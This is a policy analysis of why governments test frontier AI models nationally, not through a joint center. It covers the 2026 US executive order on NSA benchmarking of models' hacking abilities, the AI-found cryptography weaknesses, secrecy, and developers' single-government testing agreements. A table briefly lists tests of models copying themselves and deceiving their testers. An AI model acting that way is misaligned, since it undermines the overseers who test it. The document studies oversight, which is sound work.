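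On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that gave the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to create a "classified benchmarking process" for the hacking abilities of AI models. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the developers and the government choose together. Participation is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not require a licence, preclearance or permit to release a new model.

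Developers have less choice about the first stage. They can decline to hand over a model but can't opt out of the NSA's assessment, and they may never learn the results, because the government shares them only "as appropriate" (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA may also have more influence in practice than the order gives it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the agency occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models", but it named neither the models nor its sources. If the report is right, some American testing works like the licensing that the order disclaims.

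Officials finished the details of the framework by the August deadline but kept them from the public. Constantin (2026) explained in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and the threshold are classified, and that the rest of the framework is unclassified but unpublished. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic saw a draft. Forlini (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to show it to anyone beyond a select group of companies.

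In June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews of models while they put the order into effect, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter that praised the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let CAISI publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). His main example was CAISI's public evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in which CAISI had warned American businesses about security weaknesses.

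The order gives foreign governments no role. Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence services, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026). Under it, the secretary of state is to share with allies, "as appropriate", findings about foreign AI that threatens the United States. Neither text provides for telling allies what American testers learn about American models, which are the ones a joint center would most need to test. The memorandum has a classified annex, which may contain such arrangements.

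### Theft and attack

A joint center would also be another place where models could be stolen. The June memorandum directs American agencies to help AI companies vet their staff, secure their data centers and resist distillation, which copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. The NSA said on 8 December 2026 that foreign spies were "actively targeting" the companies' technology and people, according to The Straits Times' *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (2026). A center with ten members would employ people from ten countries, each with its own vetting, so a spy would need to pass only the weakest country's checks.

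Advocates of pooling can argue that one guarded site is safer than ten if ten institutes would otherwise hold copies of the same unreleased model. But in 2026 hardly any government outside the United States and Britain had access to such models, so a joint center would have added a site without replacing many.

A tester doesn't always need a copy of the model. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) notes that "access" can mean using a model through a service that the company controls. The weights then stay on the company's computers, and the tester only sends questions and reads answers. This works well for ordinary tests but badly for secret questions about weapons, because the company's systems would receive them. A government can avoid that by running the model in its own secure facility, but then it has to guard the model. An international center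 would face the same dilemma and have more governments to satisfy.

Models' hacking ability also creates a conflict of interest. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a common operating system, the software's maker can fix it and protect every user. An intelligence agency may prefer to keep the flaw secret and use it against its targets. The NSA does both defensive and offensive work. According to New York Times reporting summarised by Defense One, the agency has been experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos model to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well it finds weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Defense One (2026) reported that Jim Himes, a Democratic congressman, said in May that it would be "insane" not to give the NSA "the most capable hacking tools". Tim Kosiba, the agency's deputy director, said in August that the agency wants "access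 to all the models".

The June order also provides for defence, by setting up a clearinghouse where agencies and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of repairs. A joint center could do this for more countries, but all its members would learn of each flaw at about the same time, and any of them could repair, leak or use it. A government that wanted to keep a flaw for its own spies would have good reason to test the model at home first.

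No American official has publicly made this argument against joint testing. It is an inference from what the NSA does with the models, and it applies much more to cyber capabilities than to biological ones. The United States, Britain and most other countries have renounced biological weapons by treaty, so they should not want to keep a model's bioweapon recipe for their own use.

### The cryptography dispute

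In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography protecting the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and state secrets private. The researchers made the discovery, which governments wanted to keep secret, during a routine kind of test on unreleased models, and they told the US government.

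VandeHei reported that talks between the companies and the administration had been going on since the summer. Google took part to a lesser extent. The companies had not broken the encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The public learned of the problem on 2 December, when the NSA and two other American agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*), but the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive government networks to switch faster to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers.

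A day later the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Faisal's (2026) summary of the story, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, says the agency wanted any further work confined to a small team that would coordinate closely with it. VandeHei also reported a request to pause and said it was unclear whether every company had agreed. Some intelligence officials feared that China could steal the research and use it to break encryption.

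Anthropic and OpenAI announced no pause in their statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models, and that they would not publish their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries. They also defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate work would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. On 8 December the NSA said that it was "not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports". *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) observed that the agency did not say whether it had asked for a pause.

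The parties disagree about whether to continue the research, but they seem to agree that few people should see the details, which is a serious problem for a joint center. Anthropic and OpenAI say they test their models' cryptographic abilities to learn what the models can do before release, and a joint center would have the same purpose. If the center had found the same weaknesses, its rules would have required it to tell all its members, and some of them might have rushed to exploit the weaknesses before anyone could replace the encryption.

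The same episode gives other countries a reason to want an international testing center, because they use the same encryption and have had to take the American account largely on trust. Clark and Roussi (2026), in *The US encryption push unnerves Europe’s cybersecurity apparatus*, reported that European officials feared having to rely on American intelligence agencies as the final judges of Europe’s digital security.

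### How much testing needs secrets?

A center could do a lot of useful work without classified information. The table below is a rough classification, and some tests within each row are more sensitive than others.

| Kind of test | What has to stay secret | Who does it already |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, languages, accuracy | Little beyond the test questions | The Network, in its joint exercises |
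| Copying itself to other computers, deceiving its testers | Little beyond the test questions | Private groups, such as METR and Apollo Research |
| Hacking a practice network | Techniques that would work on real targets | AISI, which publishes some results |
| Help with biological weapons | Data sets and ways around safeguards | AISI and American agencies |
| Help with nuclear weapons | Most questions and answers | American agencies and national laboratories |

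Secrecy can't explain why governments have no joint center for the tests in the top two rows. METR in California and Apollo Research in London study some of the most worrying behaviour in AI models, and neither is part of a government. AISI's work on hacking is only partly secret, since the public knows roughly what AISI found in Mythos and can use many of the same tools.

Open-weight models would also be a good subject for a joint center. Anyone can download them, so theft is not a concern, and every government faces the same ones. The White House has left them out of its new testing programme, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026). The center could fill that gap without access to American secrets, though it would need to be careful about publishing ways to misuse the models.

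A center could have two tiers. The open tier would employ staff from every member state and publish most of its work. The closed tier would employ people with security clearances, keep its computers separate, and run tests involving weapons or unpatched software flaws. More than ten countries can agree on common rules for classified documents, as NATO's members have, though each member decides which secrets to contribute.

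American critics have proposed a similar division within the United States. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold for covered models and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider can catch mistakes. It recommends that research centers such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments. These centers already do classified work for the Defense Department, take no money from the developers they would assess, and have secure buildings and cleared staff. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

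This would be a sensible reform for one country, because everyone involved would hold an American clearance under American law. Ten countries would first have to decide who could enter the closed tier. If they admitted every member, the United States would probably withhold its best material. If they admitted only a few, the others would be paying for a center that kept its most important findings from them, and it would no longer be fully joint, since that requires sharing results with all members.

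The closed tier could instead send every member a short verdict, for example that a model gives substantial help with biological weapons and that its safeguards are weak. A government could act on that without learning how to make the weapons. It would have to trust the testers, as most governments already must when AISI publishes a warning.

### Two allies and ten states

Britain and the United States come closest to sharing everything. Since 1958 a treaty has let them exchange information about nuclear weapon design that most allies never see. They also both belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, told CEPA that its partnership with the US government was "very robust", and CEPA's article attributes this to the alliance. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before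 release and published the results.

The cryptography discovery shows both the strength and the limits of this relationship. Britain's NCSC learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, could tell journalists that it was new and valid. But although Britain had at least some of the information, the United States decided what to disclose. When the journalists asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse said those questions were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

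The news also passed between intelligence partners, not through the Network. That channel suits secret material, but it doesn't entitle Britain to hear about the next discovery. Washington can choose which secrets to share, and in 2026 the same administration asked developers to temporarily withhold new models from AISI.

A joint center would be much harder to arrange among ten members than among a few, even if they all trusted one another fairly well. Intelligence partners normally need permission from the country that supplied a secret before passing it to a third country. Britain could not bring American weapons data to a center without American permission, and the United States would have to consider each additional member before giving it.

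The risk of leaks also grows with the number of members. Suppose that each member independently has a 2 per cent chance of leaking a given secret in a year. The figure is invented, but it shows the effect. The chance that n members keep the secret for t years is

0.98^(nt)

Two allies would have about an 82 per cent chance of keeping a secret for five years, compared with about 36 per cent for ten members. Good security could lower the yearly risk of a leak, but to match the two allies, each of the ten members would have to cut its risk to about a fifth.

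Security is a weak explanation for why the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, which belong to both the Network and the Five Eyes, keep testing separately. They have exchanged secrets for decades, and a joint center for those four would avoid many of the problems that Kenya's or Singapore's membership would raise. They have not built one, so they evidently have other reasons to keep their institutes, such as the advice and influence that a national body gives them.

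### Will better models weaken the obstacle?

Governments may lose some of their knowledge advantage. In the cryptography case, the companies told the NSA about a discovery, and the agency's code-breaking experts were apparently surprised by how fast the work was going. If models can work out more of what states now keep secret, testers will depend less on government files. An international center could then hire from companies and universities and still understand much of what it found.

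The other pressures are likely to increase. A model that can find weaknesses in encryption is more valuable to a thief than one that writes good essays. Its test results are also more dangerous, and an intelligence agency has more to gain from seeing them first. American policy moved in this direction as the models improved. In 2024, TRAINS supplemented open testing. By the summer of 2026, the NSA had taken over judging models' hacking ability, and CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing.

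Individual secrets do expire. By August 2026, four months after Anthropic announced Mythos, several developers had introduced models with similar hacking abilities, according to Defense One. Knowing that such a model was possible was by then worth little to a spy. The cryptographic weaknesses should also lose much of their value as organisations replace the affected systems. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish doing so in the first half of 2027, while the NCSC's deadline for the highest-priority British systems is the end of 2030. (Anyone who has stored old encrypted messages could still try to read them.)

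Governments could therefore share their findings with a center after a delay, once companies had repaired the flaws or rival models had caught up. This would help the center's members improve their tests and check whether earlier warnings had been right, but the findings would come too late to help them decide what to do about a model about to be released.

Governments might make exceptions even to strict secrecy for warnings about imminent danger. Bradley can imagine sharing such warnings with China if a model could help someone build a biological weapon, since no government would gain from letting that happen. Sharing warnings about hacking is harder, because the state that finds a weakness first may want to use it. The most sensitive cyber testing will therefore probably stay with national governments, or among a few close allies, for as long as new models keep finding new weaknesses.

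## How much did the 2025 change in United States policy matter?

Governments had already chosen national institutes and a loose network when Trump returned to office in January 2025, so the change in United States policy can't explain the original choice. The Biden administration had also never offered to pool its most sensitive tests. The new policy may explain why governments added so little to these arrangements afterwards, since the Trump administration has publicly rejected global governance of AI several times and a joint testing center could do little without access to American models.

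### The new policy

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, according to *US removes ‘safety’ from AI Safety Institute* (2025). This ended the order's reporting requirements for developers. Three days later Trump signed a new order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, but the American institute stayed open.

Vice President JD Vance presented the new policy to other governments in February 2025 at the AI summit in Paris, telling them that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" (German Marshall Fund, *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?*). The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (Opinio Juris, 2025) treats this refusal as the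 turning point in British policy. The American institute chaired the Network at the time but had no part in the summit.

In March NIST removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of its partner scientists. But in late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported on a draft press release that kept "safety" in the institute's proposed name and gave the institute largely the same duties as before, including international work.

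A few days later the word had gone. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, issued on 3 June 2025, announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and gave CAISI six instructions:

- develop security guidelines and help industry write voluntary standards
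- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons
- assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition
- look for security flaws and covert foreign influence in adversaries' systems
- work with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies on tests
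- represent American interests abroad

Under the last instruction, CAISI is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". A joint testing center would not itself regulate companies, but the EU would probably be a member, and its AI Office could use the center's findings in an investigation of an American company. An official who took the instruction seriously would therefore have good reason to oppose such a center, or at least to keep its results from the EU.

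The other five instructions changed less. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie welcomed the announcement on behalf of an American advocacy group as "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". This fairly describes CAISI's domestic testing, but its terms for working with other countries became harder.

The AI Action Plan followed on 23 July 2025. According to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026), it recommended that CAISI lead the evaluation of frontier models for national security risks, build testing programmes with the security agencies and research institutions, and help collect intelligence on foreign AI projects. The agencies assigned to this work were all American. The plan's chapter on diplomacy dealt with export controls and with countering Chinese influence in international governance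 bodies. On the same day, Trump signed an order to promote exports of American AI.

That September, at the United Nations, Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). Five months later, he told the AI summit in New Delhi, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

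The administration's actions were milder than its speeches. It kept the United States in the Network and hosted the members in San Diego in December 2025. It also endorsed the New Delhi summit declaration, which Brookings (2026) took as a sign that Washington might support voluntary, nonbinding cooperation. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but open to working with allies on some security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

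A joint testing center falls between what the administration accepts and what it rejects. Developers could take part voluntarily, and the center would have no power to block a model. But it would closely resemble a supranational body, with its own budget and staff and a council of states that decided what to test.

### Why did the Network drop "safety" from its name?

The Network's members first discussed a new name in July 2025, at a meeting in Canada. The head of South Korea's institute described the discussion in an interview with Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*. Some members blocked a change proposed after the British and American institutes took new names. The members also agreed that their governments' diverging policies should not stop them from working together, and that Britain would take over leadership from the United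 States after November.

By December the opposition had ended. In *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, Hersey and Yoo (2025) saw a draft document that explained the name change as a "re-focus" of the group's priorities. The UK government used the same word publicly and attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. Its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, spoke about trust, and AISI's director said the approach to evaluating AI "has to be global too". Neither mentioned the United States.

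No public document shows that Washington asked for the new name, and it is not known who proposed it in July, who objected, or what changed their minds. The case for American pressure is circumstantial. The proposal came weeks after the American renaming, and the administration was removing the word "safety" from its own institutions. Members who wanted to keep the United States in the group may have considered a duller name a small concession.

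Britain had its own reasons, since its institute had dropped the word "safety" from its name in February 2025. That change is also hard to trace to Washington. It came in the same week as Vance's speech in Paris, and a government is unlikely to plan a new name in a few days, although British ministers had known since November who the next president would be. Tech Brew (2025) noted a similar mood in Britain and the EU but left open whether the administration's cues had caused it. Lawfare later ranked Trump's influence first among the causes of a wider turn from AI's risks to its benefits, ahead of geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's record of success.

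Britain's new role as coordinator is weak evidence that the United States retreated. The United States became "inaugural Chair" in 2024, a title that suggested other countries would later take over, and it hosted the meeting at which it handed the role to Britain.

American influence is much easier to document in what the Network publishes. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that the guidance members completed in Seoul in 2026 builds most of all on an existing NIST document. NIST wrote that the San Diego consensus reflects many of CAISI's ongoing efforts, and that CAISI takes part in the Network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The administration had a reason to stay in the Network because it could use it to pursue its aim of dominating standards. That reason does not apply to a joint center, which would need American money and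 models in return for influence the United States already has.

### What was the Biden administration willing to pool?

The 2025 change does not appear to have prevented a joint center, since the public record shows no earlier plan for one that the new administration cancelled. Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, launched the Network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, six months before the election. The members adopted their mission statement two weeks after Trump won, and some may have lowered their ambitions because of his victory, but the statement they had signed in Seoul was already just as loose.

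In NIST's fact sheet on the San Francisco launch, the Biden administration wrote that it hoped to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". It offered its partners technical staff, a common research agenda on faked content and a joint statement on risk assessment. The statement lists six qualities of a good assessment, including transparency and reproducibility, and notes that each member works in its own context. The United States contributed $3.8 million to the research funding through USAID, its foreign aid agency, mainly for work in poorer partner countries. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025, and some of the money may never have been spent.

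The fact sheet also describes the TRAINS taskforce, which kept the tests for weapons risks among American agencies. The taskforce's purposes included maintaining "American leadership in AI development", language that would also have fit United States policy a year later.

| Subject | Biden administration | Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| Global bodies for AI | Wanted common approaches, voluntarily adopted | Rejects "global governance" but accepts some voluntary cooperation |
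| The Network | Co-founded and chaired it | Stayed in, handed over to Britain, uses it to promote American methods |
| Joint exercises | General abilities of an open-weight model | Two in 2025, none published since July of that year |
| Tests for weapons risks | American agencies, plus some joint work with Britain | American agencies, with a larger role for the NSA |
| Foreign regulation | No comparable instruction to the institute | CAISI must guard against "burdensome" rules |

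The Biden administration worked most closely with Britain on testing. In 2024, the two countries' institutes jointly tested unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This shows what a willing American government could do with one close ally, but each institute kept its own agreements and staff, and neither government proposed to merge them or include other countries.

The joint testing exercises offer a rough check on whether the new policy kept this cooperation from growing. According to the fact sheet, the first was a pilot for broader exercises. Two more followed, but the series stopped after July 2025. That was half a year after Trump took office and a month after Lutnick's instructions, so the timing fits a loss of American interest fairly well.

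It also fits other explanations. Members put their effort into written guidance instead. Britain could have organised an exercise on an open-weight model after San Diego without American help. The members' work on methods went further than in 2024, when they had no common guidance.

A Harris administration would probably have supported more joint exercises and perhaps a small secretariat. It might have repeated the tests with Britain and invited a third country. There is little sign that it would have given a center run by ten governments access to American models. The Network lost some momentum and goodwill because of the 2025 change, but governments had not been on course to build a joint center before it.

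### More American testing in 2026

The administration's interest in testing revived in the spring of 2026. In May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* described as a "sharp change" from the earlier emphasis on speed. CAISI also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan. It had never stopped testing, despite turnover in its leadership. Its new director, Chris Fall, replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee whom the administration had reportedly pushed out after four days.

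That same month NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a group of outside organisations, dropped "safety" from its name. The National (2026) reported that the consortium's goals now included innovation and adoption, but that all six of its task groups would work on measurement and evaluation. The government was testing more while talking about safety less, so the new names are a poor measure of how much testing it did. The executive order of June 2026 then gave the NSA the lead in judging models' hacking abilities.

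Trump's order of 29 September, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". His science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the order applied it to AI in general. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found in December that some agencies still used the old term.

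CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its third name in less than three years, but its work continued. In November the center asked for public comments on draft guidance for evaluating "SI-driven uplift", the extra help people get from a model (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). Foreign institutes can presumably comment too.

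The changes in who runs American AI policy matter more for foreign partners. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) lists the other known members as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It is to consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, but foreign governments are not on the list.

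A week later, news emerged that the White House was also taking closer control of the institute. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, said that about six months earlier Lutnick had invited Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. Three of the institute's senior officials would now move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

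These moves put American testing closer to the president and the intelligence services. Engineers at AISI or Japan's institute can still discuss methods with their counterparts at NIST, but those counterparts have less say over what the United States shares. A president's close advisers might be able to agree to a joint project faster than a standards agency could, but they have announced none so far.

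### Why doesn't more testing lead to more pooling?

The United States government believes in testing but has little need for a joint center, because it can do most of the testing it wants by itself. The leading developers are American and already give CAISI access. The weapons laboratories and the NSA supply expertise that most of the Network's members lack. Other countries could contribute money, native speakers for tests in other languages and, in Britain's case, some excellent testers. But Washington can get British help through a bilateral arrangement, without admitting eight more governments.

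The purpose of the tests also matters. CAISI compares American models with foreign ones and reports on international competition. Its partners can learn from those comparisons, but the United States runs them to keep its lead, and a joint center that gave every member the same findings would reduce that lead.

Growing American spending does not make an international center better value for money, because the United States has shown no interest in closing its own facilities in exchange for a share in a joint one.

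The revival of testing did remove one American objection to a joint testing center. In 2025 an official could have dismissed such a center as more hand-wringing. A year later the administration was testing models before release, so it could object only to sharing the work. The German Marshall Fund advises Europeans to make use of this by presenting cooperation as a response to catastrophic risk, cybersecurity or children's safety and avoiding the phrase "AI safety". That may well win them more exchanges of information, but it would not give the United States a reason to share control of its tests.

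### The case for national control

Kratsios told the New Delhi summit that AI governance must serve "the particular needs and interests of particular people, and so it must be local". He argued that AI can't lead to a better future under "bureaucracies and centralized control". The administration instead proposes that other countries build their own AI on American chips, cloud services and models, with American technology as the common benchmark.

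The United States has reasons to oppose an international center besides wanting to sell chips. American voters can remove a government that tests badly or delays a useful product, but not the council of an international center. If the center delayed an American model, the developer and its customers would suffer much of the loss, while most of the states voting would have no frontier developer of their own. Members could also use the center to learn American technical secrets. The administration has reason to fear that international bodies will give China a say, although China is not a member of the Network and a center could exclude it.

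Kratsios's argument for local governance is stronger against global regulation than against joint testing. Countries can reasonably differ on privacy or on what a chatbot may say to a child, but whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent doesn't depend on the country. A joint center could test for that ability and leave each government to decide how to respond, which would keep governance as local as Kratsios wants.

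Critics also object that the rest of the world must live with the consequences of American decisions. Nonzero's *Trump’s Dangerous AI Nationalism* said that effective global governance is a very remote prospect while one of the two AI superpowers has a president who rejects the whole idea. Axios warned that after an AI disaster the United States might not be part of any global agreement on how to respond.

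In 2025, the administration's answer was that the largest risks were imaginary. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts*, Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation", although other countries repeatedly raised it at the same meeting. An official can doubt that AI will end humanity and still worry about cyberattacks, a concern in Lutnick's instructions. But the less seriously the administration took the largest risks, the less it saw to gain from a costly international effort against them. By late 2026 it had classified its tests of models' hacking abilities and put its intelligence chief in charge of AI policy, which made it harder to argue that nothing serious was at stake. Any president could use the accountability argument, which is now stronger than the claim that the risks are imaginary.

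### One administration or any American government?

Congress has also treated AI testing as a national task. In 2024 the House Science Committee passed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, a bill to authorize a center much like the American institute. That December, a House task force led by a Republican and a Democrat recommended advancing AI evaluations. The committee mentions no international facility in its account of the bill or the recommendation.

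Part of the obstacle to a joint testing center comes from the Trump administration. Another president could quickly withdraw the instruction about foreign regulation and stop denouncing global governance. They might also pay for a secretariat, restart the joint exercises or help fund a center for open-weight models, which would put no American secrets at risk.

Even the Biden administration limited full access to unreleased American models. Its officials kept the weapons tests at home, shared unreleased models only with Britain and spoke of maintaining American leadership, although models could do much less damage then than they can now. A future administration of either party would probably do the same, regardless of its institute's name.

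The 2025 change may cause lasting problems even if a friendlier president follows, because other governments have now seen how easily a president can reverse American AI policy. Trump revoked Biden's main AI policy within a day of taking office. A treaty would bind the United States more firmly, but it needs the votes of two thirds of the Senate. Without one, the other members of a joint center would have to spend years building a facility that the next American president could cut off from the models it was built to test.

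## Why did developers make agreements with single governments?

Testing before release is voluntary in Britain and the United States, so testers work with whatever the developer agrees to provide. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so any institution that wants to test unreleased ones needs terms those companies will accept.

So far the companies have made separate agreements with single governments. They may firmly prefer this, or they may have had nobody else to sign with. They have publicly explained some of their reasons, and in 2026 several also described the international arrangements they would like.

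### The agreements from 2023 to 2026

The earliest promises were political. In June 2023 Sunak announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. A month later Jack Clark of Anthropic told the UN Security Council that the world could not trust a few big companies to guarantee the safety of their systems. He thought the most useful step would be to develop ways to test for dangerous abilities and flaws (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can’t be trusted*).

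At Bletchley that November, a larger group of developers joined governments in supporting tests before and after a model's release. The British chair recorded this in a statement, not a contract. The statement did not settle which version of a model the testers would get, how long they would have it, or whether a bad test result would delay the launch.

Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading developers had yet to act on their promise to let the British institute test new models before release. Anthropic did so that June with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the institute shared its results with its American counterpart.

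The American institute announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. They were memorandums of understanding, which set out what each side intends to do. The institute would receive major new models before and after their release, study with the companies how to measure and reduce risks, and suggest safety improvements. It planned to work closely with AISI on those suggestions, so the agreements allowed a second government to be involved.

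The May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI follow the same pattern. NIST wrote that they were flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI, and that CAISI would be the industry's main government contact for testing. A developer can therefore deal with one office instead of ten agencies. A spokesperson told Axios that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under updated memorandums. The government probably asked to renegotiate them.

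Microsoft signed with Britain as well. The company wrote in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) that it would develop data sets and procedures with NIST for adversarial tests, which look for unexpected behaviour and ways to misuse a model. It would work with AISI to study how to test dangerous capabilities and safeguards, and how chatbots deal with people in sensitive situations. AISI called for "sustained two-way collaboration" between governments and developers, according to ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing*. Britain had already signed memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, covering both security research and the use of the companies' AI in public services.

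| Arrangement | Access and timing | Confidentiality | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley promises, 2023 | Tests before and after release, for no set period | Governments share results where they safely can | The developer |
| American institute with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2024 | Major new models, before and after release | Not in the announcement | The developer, who receives suggestions |
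| AISI with Microsoft, 2026 | Tests of frontier models, for no set period | Not in the announcement | The developer |
| CAISI with five developers, 2026 | Models before and after release, often with weaker safeguards or none | Allows classified testing; staff from other agencies can take part | The developer, who makes any improvements voluntarily |

NIST's 2026 announcement does not specify a minimum time for a test or whether CAISI may share its findings with a foreign institute, and both terms would matter a great deal to a joint center. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted joint work by the American and British institutes in 2024, so they did not object to sharing in principle. But sharing with one close ally is a much smaller concession than sharing with nine other governments.

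### Why might a developer prefer one government?

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, came closest to openly stating a preference for dealing with a single government. He told Politico in April 2024 that companies could not satisfy every jurisdiction separately and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. He objected to repeated demands, which a joint center might reduce.

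Microsoft gave a different reason. It wrote that testing for national security risks depends on expertise "uniquely held" by bodies such as CAISI and AISI and the agencies they work with. In the same announcement, it promised to work on testing methods with other institutes through the Network. It was also helping institutions in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore extend a set of safety tests to more languages. But it has announced agreements with only two governments to test its frontier models. A jointly funded center would meet Microsoft's stated requirement if governments lent it people with the same expertise.

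A developer also has good reason to limit how many people see an unreleased model. OpenAI has made part of this argument. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that the company preferred that the federal government, rather than the states, require independent assessments, because it could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications, security and access to "highly sensitive information". The same argument applies to ten national institutes with ten sets of security rules, and it could even favor a single center if the center's rules were as strict as the American ones.

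Developers have said much less about trade secrets, so that motive is largely an inference. A tester may learn a model's capabilities months before competitors do, as well as its launch date and how its safeguards fail. Members of the Network have their own AI companies, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada. An American developer might worry that a French or Canadian employee of a joint center would later work for one of these companies. CAISI staff can also move to a competitor, but the developer can at least sue them in an American court.

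Developers probably also wanted to avoid delaying their launches. A company that has spent heavily on a new model loses sales each week it waits, and a rival may launch first. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported that both companies had released new models in the week since their CEOs called for the industry to "pace the frontier". A single institute can fit its tests around a launch date and send early findings directly to the company's engineers. That would be harder for an international center if its member governments had to approve each test plan, although they could leave such decisions to its director.

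The home government also has more to offer than a joint center would. It buys AI, controls exports, writes the rules and can protect a company from foreign spies. MeriTalk pointed out that the May 2026 agreements came as the Pentagon was making deals with major technology companies. No developer has said that it accepts testing to win contracts, and CAISI does not award them. Still, a company that sells to the Pentagon has an interest in good relations with the rest of the government.

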